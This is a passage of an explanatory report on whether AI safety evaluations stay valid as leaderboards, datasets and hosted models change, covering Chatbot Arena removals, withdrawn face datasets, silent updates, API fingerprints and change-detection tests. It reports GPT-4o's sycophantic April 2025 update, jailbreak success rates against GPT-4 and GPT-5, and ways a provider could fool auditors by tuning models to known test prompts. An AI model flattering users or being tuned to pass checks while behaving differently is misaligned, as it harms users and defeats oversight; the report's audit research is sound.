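The operator chooses the strengths that best fit all recorded comparisons together. Suppose M has met only model C and won 60% of the time, while N has met only model D and also won 60%. C and D have split their comparisons evenly, so the formula gives M and N equal strength. Users then compare C and D many more times, and D's overall share of wins rises to 60%. D is now 1.5 times as strong as C. Because N is 1.5 times as strong as D, it is now 2.25 times as strong as C, while M remains at 1.5 times. The formula now predicts that N would beat M 60%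 of the time, although neither has answered another question.

Small changes matter because many models have similar scores. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) tested 394 leaderboard claims that one provider's model was better than another's. Only three passed an ordinary statistical test. None passed the paper's main test after allowing for the possibility that the winner's developer had privately tried 27 variants and published the best. A safety report that quotes a rank without the score and its margin of error may therefore rely on a difference that was never established.

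Saving the final table isn't enough to reconstruct such changes. In *Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations*, Long (2026) constructed an example with 1,000 systems in which the same final table fitted two different histories. The timing to be inferred was 23.03 in one history and 75.13 in the other, and the table alone could not show which was correct. The example is artificial, so it shows that the ambiguity is possible, not that real leaderboards have it to this degree. Long's main real data comes from repeated public copies of two leaderboards, LiveBench and the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. A companion paper, *Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting*, gives a mathematical argument that repeated copies can narrow down a common history where a final table alone leaves it open.

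### Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over a changing leaderboard concerns Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023. Users enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 243 public models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

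They found that the operators had silently "deprecated" 205 of the 243 models, reducing their share of comparisons to nearly zero without notice. The official list had only 47 deprecated models. Even if all 47 were among the 205, 158 were missing from the list, so someone who relied on it would have missed most of the removals.

Singh and colleagues found that 88% to 89% of open models had disappeared from the comparisons, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Under their published policy, the operators could retire a model after 3,000 votes if there were newer models in the same series "and/or" if several providers offered something better at the same price or less. Outsiders could not check whether a particular removal met these conditions, partly because the policy didn't define a series or specify which prices counted.

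When a model is removed from the comparisons, its record stops changing but the questions don't. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but 20% on the second. Most early comparisons used the first kind, and most later ones used the second. When D took part throughout, its later wins against B offset its earlier losses. When they removed D halfway through, it had no later wins to offset those losses, and B and C ranked too high while A and D ranked too low.

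A second simulation, with seven models, restricted which pairs could be compared. The formula then ranked four of the models wrongly, although it had ranked all seven correctly when every pair could be compared. At the extreme, if two groups of models have never been compared with each other, no unique set of ratings exists for all of them. The simulations show how removals can distort a ranking, but they do not measure how far the Arena's own ranks were wrong.

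In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena did not dispute the number of removed models. It promised to explain retirements more clearly and to mark retired models. It objected to other parts of the paper, mainly those on private testing. Singh and colleagues had found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that developers could choose to publish only their best result. They argued that this inflates scores because the highest of several uncertain measurements is likely to be partly due to luck.

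The two sides disagree about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replies that such numbers follow from the spread of scores that Singh and colleagues assumed. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena points out that the margins of error overlap, which is a good defence of the scoring method but also means that a gap of several places may be due to chance alone.

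Publishing the scores of every private variant would help settle the argument. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found the Arena's first public response disappointing because it did not address the unpublished scores. A later auditor also lacks those scores, and no archive can supply them if only the Arena and the developers ever saw them.

The Llama 4 release also showed how a rank can be credited to the wrong model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta's entry was a version customised to please human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. They released more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons for public review and added the downloadable Hugging Face version to the leaderboard. The original score may have been accurate for the customised version, but it did not support claims about the downloadable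 one.

Singh and colleagues could study the removals because the leaderboard's statistics had a public change history on Hugging Face, which they supplemented with data they had collected over several months. Other operators have gone further. *Mizan* (2026), a leaderboard for Iraqi Arabic, publicly retracted the runs of two models that had scored near zero on a single part of the test, a sign of a technical failure. It revoked the certificates but kept them, and tested the models again. After improving its harness, it also reran the whole table and kept the earlier results, which let it measure how far the two rounds agreed.

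Outsiders can also keep a second copy of leaderboard results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) is a community project that converts results from many leaderboards into one format. Its converter for the ARC-AGI leaderboard also replaces informal model names with standard ones, which makes comparison easier. An auditor would still need the original file, because a wrong guess about an informal name would attach the score to another model.

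### Datasets withdrawn after criticism

Dataset owners often have better reasons for withdrawing datasets than leaderboard operators have for closing leaderboards. In 2016, Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a face recognition test with about 10 million images of some 100,000 people. A 2019 investigation found that many of the supposed celebrities were private individuals, and that the images had been taken from the internet without consent. Microsoft deleted the dataset from its website that year, but told the *Financial Times* that it had done so "because the research challenge is over". *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) instead attributes the withdrawal to the inclusion of ordinary people.

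DukeMTMC, a test for tracking people across several cameras, came from Duke University. The same investigation prompted the university to examine the dataset, and the university found that the creators had broken its ethics board's rules. The creators deleted the dataset in 2019, and one of them apologised in the student newspaper. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021) note in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* that neither dataset's website explained the removal or told researchers to stop using the data.

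Peng and colleagues looked for what remained and how often researchers still used it:

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Available from two other sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories with models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in a 20% sample of papers, 2020 only | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was representative, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives about 270 times and DukeMTMC about 365 times in 2020, the year after both were officially withdrawn. Peng and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derived dataset. Most of the continued use was indirect. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) cites a count of more than 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, 116 of them through derived datasets.

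The surviving copies of MS-Celeb-1M are a poor substitute for an official archive. Somebody uploaded the dataset to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it, but an auditor has no authoritative version to compare with that copy. The dataset's licence also forbade redistribution. Several derived datasets "clean" MS-Celeb-1M by leaving out mislabelled images, so a score on one of them does not test a claim about the original.

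Papers and trained models based on MS-Celeb-1M stayed in circulation after Microsoft withdrew it, usually with no sign that the dataset had been withdrawn. Other researchers used it to build newer datasets that test whether face recognition works equally well for different groups. A claim that a product passed such a test may therefore depend on images that Microsoft no longer offers, of people who never agreed to appear in them.

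In December 2023 the non-profit LAION took down LAION-5B, its list of more than five billion web links to captioned images, after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some links led to child sexual abuse material. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. Developers had already trained image generators on parts of the original list, and retraining on the cleaned version would not exactly reproduce those models. The original list would not allow this either, because images disappear from the linked sites. Possessing some of the material is also a crime, so an archive cannot keep everything, even with restricted access.

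Courts and regulators can require companies to delete models as well as data. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission required the company Ever to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. Once such models are deleted, nobody can rerun tests on them. Earlier results can be reanalyzed only if somebody kept the models' outputs and the order does not cover them.

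### Stopping new use without destroying the evidence

People who appear in a dataset without consent have reason to want it deleted, but checking old results requires access to it. Peng and colleagues recognise this tension. It also affects research on how being included in a dataset harms people. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) tested whether a system identifies people better or worse if they were in its training data. To study a realistic system, it used a version of MS-Celeb-1M that a group at Imperial College London still offered. If no copy had been available, the researchers would have needed another large collection of faces.

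Luccioni and colleagues propose a way to separate the two purposes. An owner who withdraws a dataset would publish a report with six parts: the reasons, a plan for withdrawing the data and limiting side effects, a way to appeal, a timeline, rules on who may still use a restricted copy and how to apply, and a check by conferences that new papers do not use the data. They think restricted copies keep their value as "research objects, legal evidence, and historical records". A permanent identifier and a central repository would let readers find the report after the original website has gone. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) similarly suggests keeping the report and the dataset's original description on a page tied to its permanent identifier.

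These proposals would have helped with MS-Celeb-1M mainly by making its status clear. They could not have recalled the copies people already had, and a conference can refuse a paper that uses the dataset only if its authors say what data they used. An owner may also decline to give the real reasons for withdrawing a dataset, particularly when giving them could mean admitting legal liability. Luccioni and colleagues accept that reports may need to omit some legal detail for this reason.

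Safety benchmarks more often need to be withdrawn for technical reasons. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework to tests whose scores no longer mean what users think. Its grounds for withdrawal include near-maximum scores by most models, answers that have leaked into training data, and many wrong labels. It cites a finding that 57% of the examined virology questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contained errors, compared with 6.5% in the test as a whole. Those errors would undermine a claim about a model's knowledge of viruses far more than a claim about its general knowledge.

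San Joaquin and colleagues propose a process with three steps. An assessor first determines whether all or only part of the benchmark has failed, then publishes a report on the affected version, the reasons, possible replacements and how to read past results, and finally notifies users. Government bodies and industry groups could also start the process, because developers have little incentive to abandon a test on which their models do well and some benchmark makers have stopped maintaining their work. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office publish lists of withdrawn safety benchmarks. People could still use the old versions with permission, for example for archiving, research on benchmarks or legal investigations. How a third party could hold a restricted copy is a separate question, and it matters even more for tests that were never public.

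Partial withdrawal would suit benchmark B if its maintainers found that 60 of the 500 requests were faulty. They would give the corrected test a new version number, list the 60 requests and keep the old version for authorised readers. Anyone with M's item-level data could then recalculate the published 98% score on the remaining 440 requests. From the average alone, they could only tell that the corrected score is between 97.7% (if all ten failures were on sound requests) and 100% (if all ten were on faulty ones).

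## Repeated measurements of models behind an unchanged name

Even if benchmark B survives in its original version, with all 500 requests and the harness that scored them, an auditor who reruns it learns about M only if the name "M" still leads to the system that the testers examined. Some researchers have checked this for hosted models by recording the identifiers that a provider attaches to its answers, and others by comparing the answers themselves.

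### From a model name to an answer

A request to a hosted model contains a model name, the user's text and some settings. If the name is an alias, the provider first looks up the snapshot it currently stands for. A router then picks machines that hold that snapshot's weights. The provider may add a system prompt or retrieved documents to the text, and a safety classifier may screen it. The serving software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes it in a batch with other users' requests. For each possible next token i, the model calculates a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

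P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Another classifier may block the finished answer before the user sees it.

A provider can change any of these steps and keep the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces how this happened to deepseek-chat, an alias of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The name has worked continuously since May 2024, but the system behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek kept the name so that developers' existing programs would still work, but as a result "we tested deepseek-chat" doesn't identify which release was tested. Since DeepSeek published the releases, an auditor can probably work out which one it was if they know the date of the test.

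Other companies have similar rules. One of Google's cloud services has an alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model, and Groq, which hosts other developers' models, automatically moves requests for some old names to newer variants.

Using a snapshot prevents this kind of move, but the system prompt and the serving infrastructure can still change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases from 2025. The version of xAI's Grok on the social network X had three incidents with altered system prompts, which xAI blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Two people using the same model name at the same moment could therefore have reached systems that worked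 differently.

Replicate, another hosting company, uses a more reliable identifier for each version of a model, a hash of its content, and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can later check that the model is identical to the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other companies they examined.

### When a name identifies a system

Ristea and Mavroudis define what a name would have to do to support a safety claim. They start with a *resolution*, a rule that leads from names to systems:

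r: I → S ∪ {⊥}

I is the set of identifiers, such as model names, and S is the set of system configurations that matter for the claim. What a name reaches may depend on circumstances c, such as the time, the region or the user's account, so r(i; c) is the configuration that name i reaches under c, or ⊥ if it leads to no system. The context C contains all the circumstances in which people want to rely on the name.

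A name has *referential stability* if it reaches the same configuration throughout the context:

stable(r, i, C) holds if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C.

A safety claim about the system called i is *bound* in context C if stable(r, i, C) holds and r(i) ≠ ⊥. This means that everyone who relies on the claim reaches the same system through the name, and that the system can still be reached. The second condition excludes retired models. A name that returns an error to everyone is stable, but nobody can use it to find the system the testers examined.

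Whether a name is stable depends on the choice of C. Requests to "M" from one account may all reach the same configuration during an afternoon, which is long enough to finish a test, but may reach several configurations over the five years of a certificate. Stability also depends on what S counts as a different configuration. Anthropic's snapshots, for example, are stable if S distinguishes systems only by their weights, but may be unstable if S also includes the safety classifiers.

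Git, the most widely used version control system, has both fixed and movable names. A commit hash is computed from the content, so it cannot later refer to different content. A tag marks a release and normally stays on the same commit, but a maintainer can move or delete it. A model snapshot is closer to a tag, because it stays fixed only as long as the provider leaves it unchanged.

### Fingerprints from the provider

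Some OpenAI API responses include a field called system_fingerprint, which the company's documentation describes as identifying the backend configuration that served the request. OpenAI advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system behind a model name has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether this field could serve as a stable reference. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they sent 116 rounds of 100 identical requests to each of six model names, about two rounds a day, and collected 69,600 values in total. They kept the prompt, the random seed and the other settings fixed, set the temperature to 0, and sent everything from one US account at one network address, so any variation in the field had to come from OpenAI's side.

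| Model name | Type | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

Even for the model name with the most stable fingerprint, two answers picked at random from the two months would have different fingerprints more than 80% of the time. An auditor who saved a fingerprint with the test of M and later received a different one could conclude almost nothing from the mismatch.

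The fingerprint field still seems to contain some information about which model answered, though much of what it contains seems to be about something else. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which it pointed to at the time, according to OpenAI's documentation. The alias gpt-4.1 shared 156 with its own dated snapshot. The other two snapshots shared no fingerprints with any other name.

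OpenAI has not made public what that something else is. A new fingerprint value might mean a new safety filter, or only that the request went to a different group of machines, so it doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed. An unchanged value doesn't prove that every filter stayed the same, either. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names resolves stably enough to support an evaluation claim. Their data supports a narrower conclusion, that the fingerprint cannot establish stability. The systems behind the names could still have been stable in every respect that matters for refusals. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface, so future auditors may not have it at all.

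### Two versions of GPT-4

Behavioural tests avoid the problem of undocumented metadata. In the best-known early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The paper's first version attracted attention for a test with 500 prime numbers. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly identified them as prime 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June.

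Critics replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test containing only primes cannot distinguish skill from a tendency to answer "yes". They gave the models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". In their view, all the tested models were equally bad at the task, and only their usual guess had changed.

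Chen and colleagues then used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that always answers "prime" would score only 50% on this test, so GPT-4's 84.0% in March seems to contradict the critics. The choice of composites probably explains much of the difference. The critics left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. At least half of these are even, and the March version of GPT-4 could recognise an even number without a long calculation.

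The test of computer code had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the June version's success rate was 70%. The critics argued more generally that later, cheaper training can change a model's behaviour without changing the capabilities it acquired in a long and expensive first stage of training.

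That is a good reason not to say that GPT-4 had become less capable, but it matters less for a safety claim, because refusing is a behaviour. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When Chen and colleagues added a popular "jailbreak", a text meant to get around the model's rules, the rates were 78% and 31%. Without the jailbreak, GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. A refusal rate measured on the March version of either model would have been wrong for the June version, sometimes by a wide margin.

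### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that a careful reader could tell apart by name. On April 24 and 25, 2025, however, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o without changing its name. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

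OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm, and on Monday began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to the old version, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again. A researcher who tested its advice to distressed users on Saturday, April 26, would have had results for a system that was no longer in use by the middle of the next week.

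OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had lacked detail. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Its checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. The tests it ran had good results, as did a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Repeating the same benchmark can therefore miss an important change if the benchmark doesn't measure the behaviour that changed.

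### Comparing two sets of answers

A more general test checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same system, without deciding beforehand which behaviour to look for. Because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the test has to distinguish this variation from a change in the system. When Chen and colleagues gave the same version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, 2.8% to 7.0% of its answers changed, depending on the version. Between the March and June versions, 27% changed.

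Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by comparing answers to the same prompt in pairs. For each pair, they count the positions at which both answers have the same character or token. They then calculate

D = (average match within the old set) + (average match within the new set) − 2 × (average match between the sets).

Suppose an auditor has ten old and ten new answers to one prompt. Two old answers match in 20 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match in only 14. The difference between the two sets, D, is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the model had not changed, D should be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a value of 12, the auditor splits the 20 answers at random into two groups of ten, recalculates D, and repeats this 1,000 times. If only 8 of the 1,000 splits give a value of 12 or more, chance alone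 would rarely produce so large a difference.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration in 77.4% of trials, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were text watermarks and various ways of storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. The test was much worse at detecting the mildest alteration, a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected changes in a model's continuations of Wikipedia articles after further training on computer code, so a change made for one purpose can affect other kinds of output.

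In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, which the paper discloses. Its endpoints passed. A difference does not mean that a model is worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

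M's weights are not published, so the auditor's old set must consist of answers that the original testers saved. If the testers had saved only one answer to each of B's 500 requests, the auditor could compare only the refusal rates, because the formula needs at least two old answers to the same prompt to measure how much they vary. The auditor could run the full test if the testers had saved ten answers to each of just 25 requests.

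### Cheaper tests and what they detect

The cost of such a test hardly matters for a single comparison when a certificate is renewed, but it does matter for someone who wants to check hundreds of endpoints every hour to find out when a change happened. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method, which sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The method uses the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some providers return with the reply. These numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests and uses random shuffles, as Gao and colleagues do, to judge whether the average has moved. Most changes to a model alter many of its weights at once, so even a meaningless prompt can reveal them.

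Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned such probabilities. The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the first token of the answer. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely. The formula for P(i) gives exp((z_1 − z_2)/T) as the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. If their scores are equal, each token appears half the time at any temperature. If a small update raises one score by 0.01 and the temperature is 0.001, the ratio becomes exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, and the other token almost never appears. The same update would have no visible effect on an ordinary prompt, where one token is already far more likely than the rest.

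The researchers find border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those whose answers vary across the three tries. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and three times each whenever they check for a change.

In both papers, the researchers tested their methods on small models they had altered by known amounts, down to a single step of further training. The table reports the results as an AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher alarm score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5. The first three rows are from the 2025 paper and the last two are from the 2026 paper, which used more models, so the two groups are only roughly comparable.

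| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The researchers used log probabilities to monitor 189 real endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at Fireworks, a hosting company, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, showed no change. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 129 fingerprints for that snapshot a few months later. The periods do not overlap, but the contrast is a further reason not to treat a new fingerprint as a new model.

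Nobody outside the companies could confirm the 37 changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one detected change was probably trivial, because the probabilities had stayed the same and only the text attached to them had changed.

The border-input method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's changelog independently confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The method failed for two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

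An alarm from either method shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether M still refuses dangerous requests. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence about refusals. If the provider loosens a classifier that reacts only to questions about poisons, the answer to "x" will stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues propose their cheap test as a first alarm that prompts a closer investigation. To support a safety claim, the auditor would also need to repeat some of the dangerous requests on a schedule, with or without an alarm.

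### Providers that expect the test

All these tests assume that the provider treats the auditor's requests like anyone else's. An hourly request for one token after the letter "x" is easy to recognise, and a provider could store the old reply and send it again. A provider could also make such requests impossible or more expensive without intending to hide a change. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when users accessed them through OpenRouter.

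Ristea and Mavroudis consider a provider that trains its new configuration to answer the expected test prompts as the old one did. More queries would not expose the change, because the two systems behave alike on everything the auditor asks. A method described in *DiFR* (2025) compares one answer from the endpoint with about 100 from a trusted copy of the model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe it as robust to attempts at evasion, but it needs a copy that the auditor can run, which is impossible for a closed model like M. Hardware attestation, in which the provider's machines sign their answers together with a record of the configuration, could expose a concealed change, but only if the provider agrees to set it up.

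Without that cooperation, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the test prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If answers to the private prompts change but answers to the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the public set. The private requests must also look like ordinary traffic, with varied accounts, locations and patterns of use. Private prompts lose some of their value once sent, because the provider can keep them. The auditor also needs earlier answers for comparison, so the original testers would have to send the private prompts once during the evaluation and keep both the prompts and the answers secret until the next check.

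## Whether published safety reports identify the model being served

An auditor who cannot tell from M's answers whether M has changed may check documents instead. The developer's safety report would have to name the exact system that the testers examined, and an outsider would have to be able to confirm that the same system is now answering requests. A checkable link from the system tested, through the published report, to the system being served is called a chain of custody. Abraham and Bucknall looked for one at nine model providers and found no complete chain at any of them.

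### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement notices and safety reports. It also has four separate questions for seven companies that host models.

One rater scored everything from public documents and ordinary access to the providers' APIs, the interfaces through which developers' programs reach a model. More than 270 rows of evidence, each with a web address, an access date and a quoted passage, support the scores. Where a page had changed, the rater consulted Internet Archive copies from one, three, six and twelve months earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar cases had received similar scores. This check would catch an unsupported score, but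 it doesn't show that a second rater scoring independently would have given the same scores.

| What the provider publishes or offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between model versions | 6 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias currently reaches | 2 |
| The exact snapshot tested, named in the safety report | 1 (partly) |
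| A way to confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular snapshot | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, so a lack of testing does not explain the zeros. One minor figure, the number of providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, is four in the paper's text but three in the score printed beside it. None of the nine appears to have replied publicly to the scorecard.

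The zero for confirming the served system depends on a strict reading of the question. The written definition requires only that an outsider can use public information to trace an API response to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it. Anthropic comes close to meeting this definition. Each of its newer model names refers to one fixed snapshot, and it says in its Claude Opus 4.7 report that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. A reader who trusts Anthropic can therefore use the model name to find the matching results. Abraham and Bucknall still gave no credit, because the name in the response is only the provider's assertion, and nothing public proves that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match those tested. Some dangerous-capability figures in Anthropic's report are also the highest found across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.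 This is a cautious way to estimate risk, but those figures may not describe the model customers use.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports a similar audit of seven developers and six hosts, which also found no complete chain. The audit looked for matching version names and a clear account of which changes lead a provider to repeat its tests. A broader survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that developers' average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to the new questions and companies added to the survey.

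### The GPT-5 report

OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-5, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), is unusually detailed, but an auditor can't identify the tested snapshot from it. OpenAI calls the main tested models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while developers who use the API can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The snapshot's date matches the card's publication date, and OpenAI says the API gives access to the thinking model, so an auditor could reasonably guess that the snapshot is gpt-5-thinking as tested. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, however, OpenAI does not confirm this in the card.

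It is harder to tell which model ChatGPT is serving because a router chooses which model answers each message. OpenAI keeps training the router, and smaller models take over when a user reaches a usage limit. The choice of model can affect safety. When OpenAI tried known jailbreaks on requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe answers 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 93.4%. The rate for "GPT-5" in ChatGPT therefore depends on how the router divides requests between models.

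Some of the test conditions were also unavailable to customers. OpenAI ran its tests for severe risks with the model set to give longer answers than the API's "high" setting allowed, and warned that this can change the results. It used the latest live versions of older models as comparisons, so their scores may differ from those published at launch. The scores also depend on OpenAI's rules, which a grading model used to judge whether each answer was unsafe. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service rather than to a snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall note that an outsider can't tell which revision was in force for the tests. If the rules later changed, the same answer could be graded differently.

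In the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI (2025) warned that the production model's performance might differ slightly from the reported figures because of system updates, final parameters or the system prompt. METR, an outside evaluator, tested an earlier checkpoint, a version saved during the model's development, so readers need a further reason to apply its results to the released model.

### Connecting the report to the model

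Replicate identifies each model version by a hash of its content, which is Abraham and Bucknall's best evidence that providers could do more. If a safety report included that hash, a later auditor could request the same version from Replicate. The scorecard's totals don't reflect this advantage, because Replicate and Amazon's AWS Bedrock both scored three out of four, although Bedrock offers nothing equivalent.

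The connection is easier to check for models with open weights, which anyone can download. The testers can hash the weight files, print the hash in their report and keep a copy of the files. A later auditor who downloads the files and gets the same hash has the tested weights and doesn't need to trust the developer or a host. The developer of a closed model like M could also publish a hash of its weights, but outsiders couldn't recompute it without the files or see whether the machine answering their requests was using them.

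Statistical tests cannot fully replace such a check. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, examined 182 model variants using only what an ordinary API returns. They could usually distinguish descendants of a known model from similar models, with an AUC between 0.85 and 1.00, but could not identify which descendant was in use. An auditor could therefore learn that M still belongs to the same family, but not whether it is the tested version. According to *Trust from afar*, no statistical test alone can rule out a provider switching models during an audit. The paper proposes attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each response, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the secret data behind it. Its experiments used GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, so they don't show that this would be affordable for M.

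Even with identical weights, two hosts may refuse different requests. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API does not have. Hosts may also store weights at different numerical precision. Together AI discloses the precision it uses for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same model, does not. The evidence kept for a refusal rate must therefore include the host and its settings.

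Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for telling the public about changes. A large enough shift in capability, or in refusals on a fixed set of requests, would require a new evaluation. A measurable drift in answers across many prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to a component, such as the system prompt, a classifier or the router, would require a notice within a set time. These notices would help M's auditor most, because M's refusals may depend on a classifier. The other two triggers depend on thresholds, and a provider could adapt to the expected prompts.

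### Terms of service that restrict benchmarking

An auditor who tests the model directly may breach the provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking. Cohere explicitly forbids using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which they could plausibly apply to benchmarking.

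The count of six includes these broader clauses, so it measures legal risk rather than how often providers stop tests. In July 2025, Anthropic used such a clause to revoke OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. The clauses may never affect a regulator or a university, since neither is an obvious competitor. But an outside evaluator who lost access halfway through a year of repeated tests could not fill the gap.

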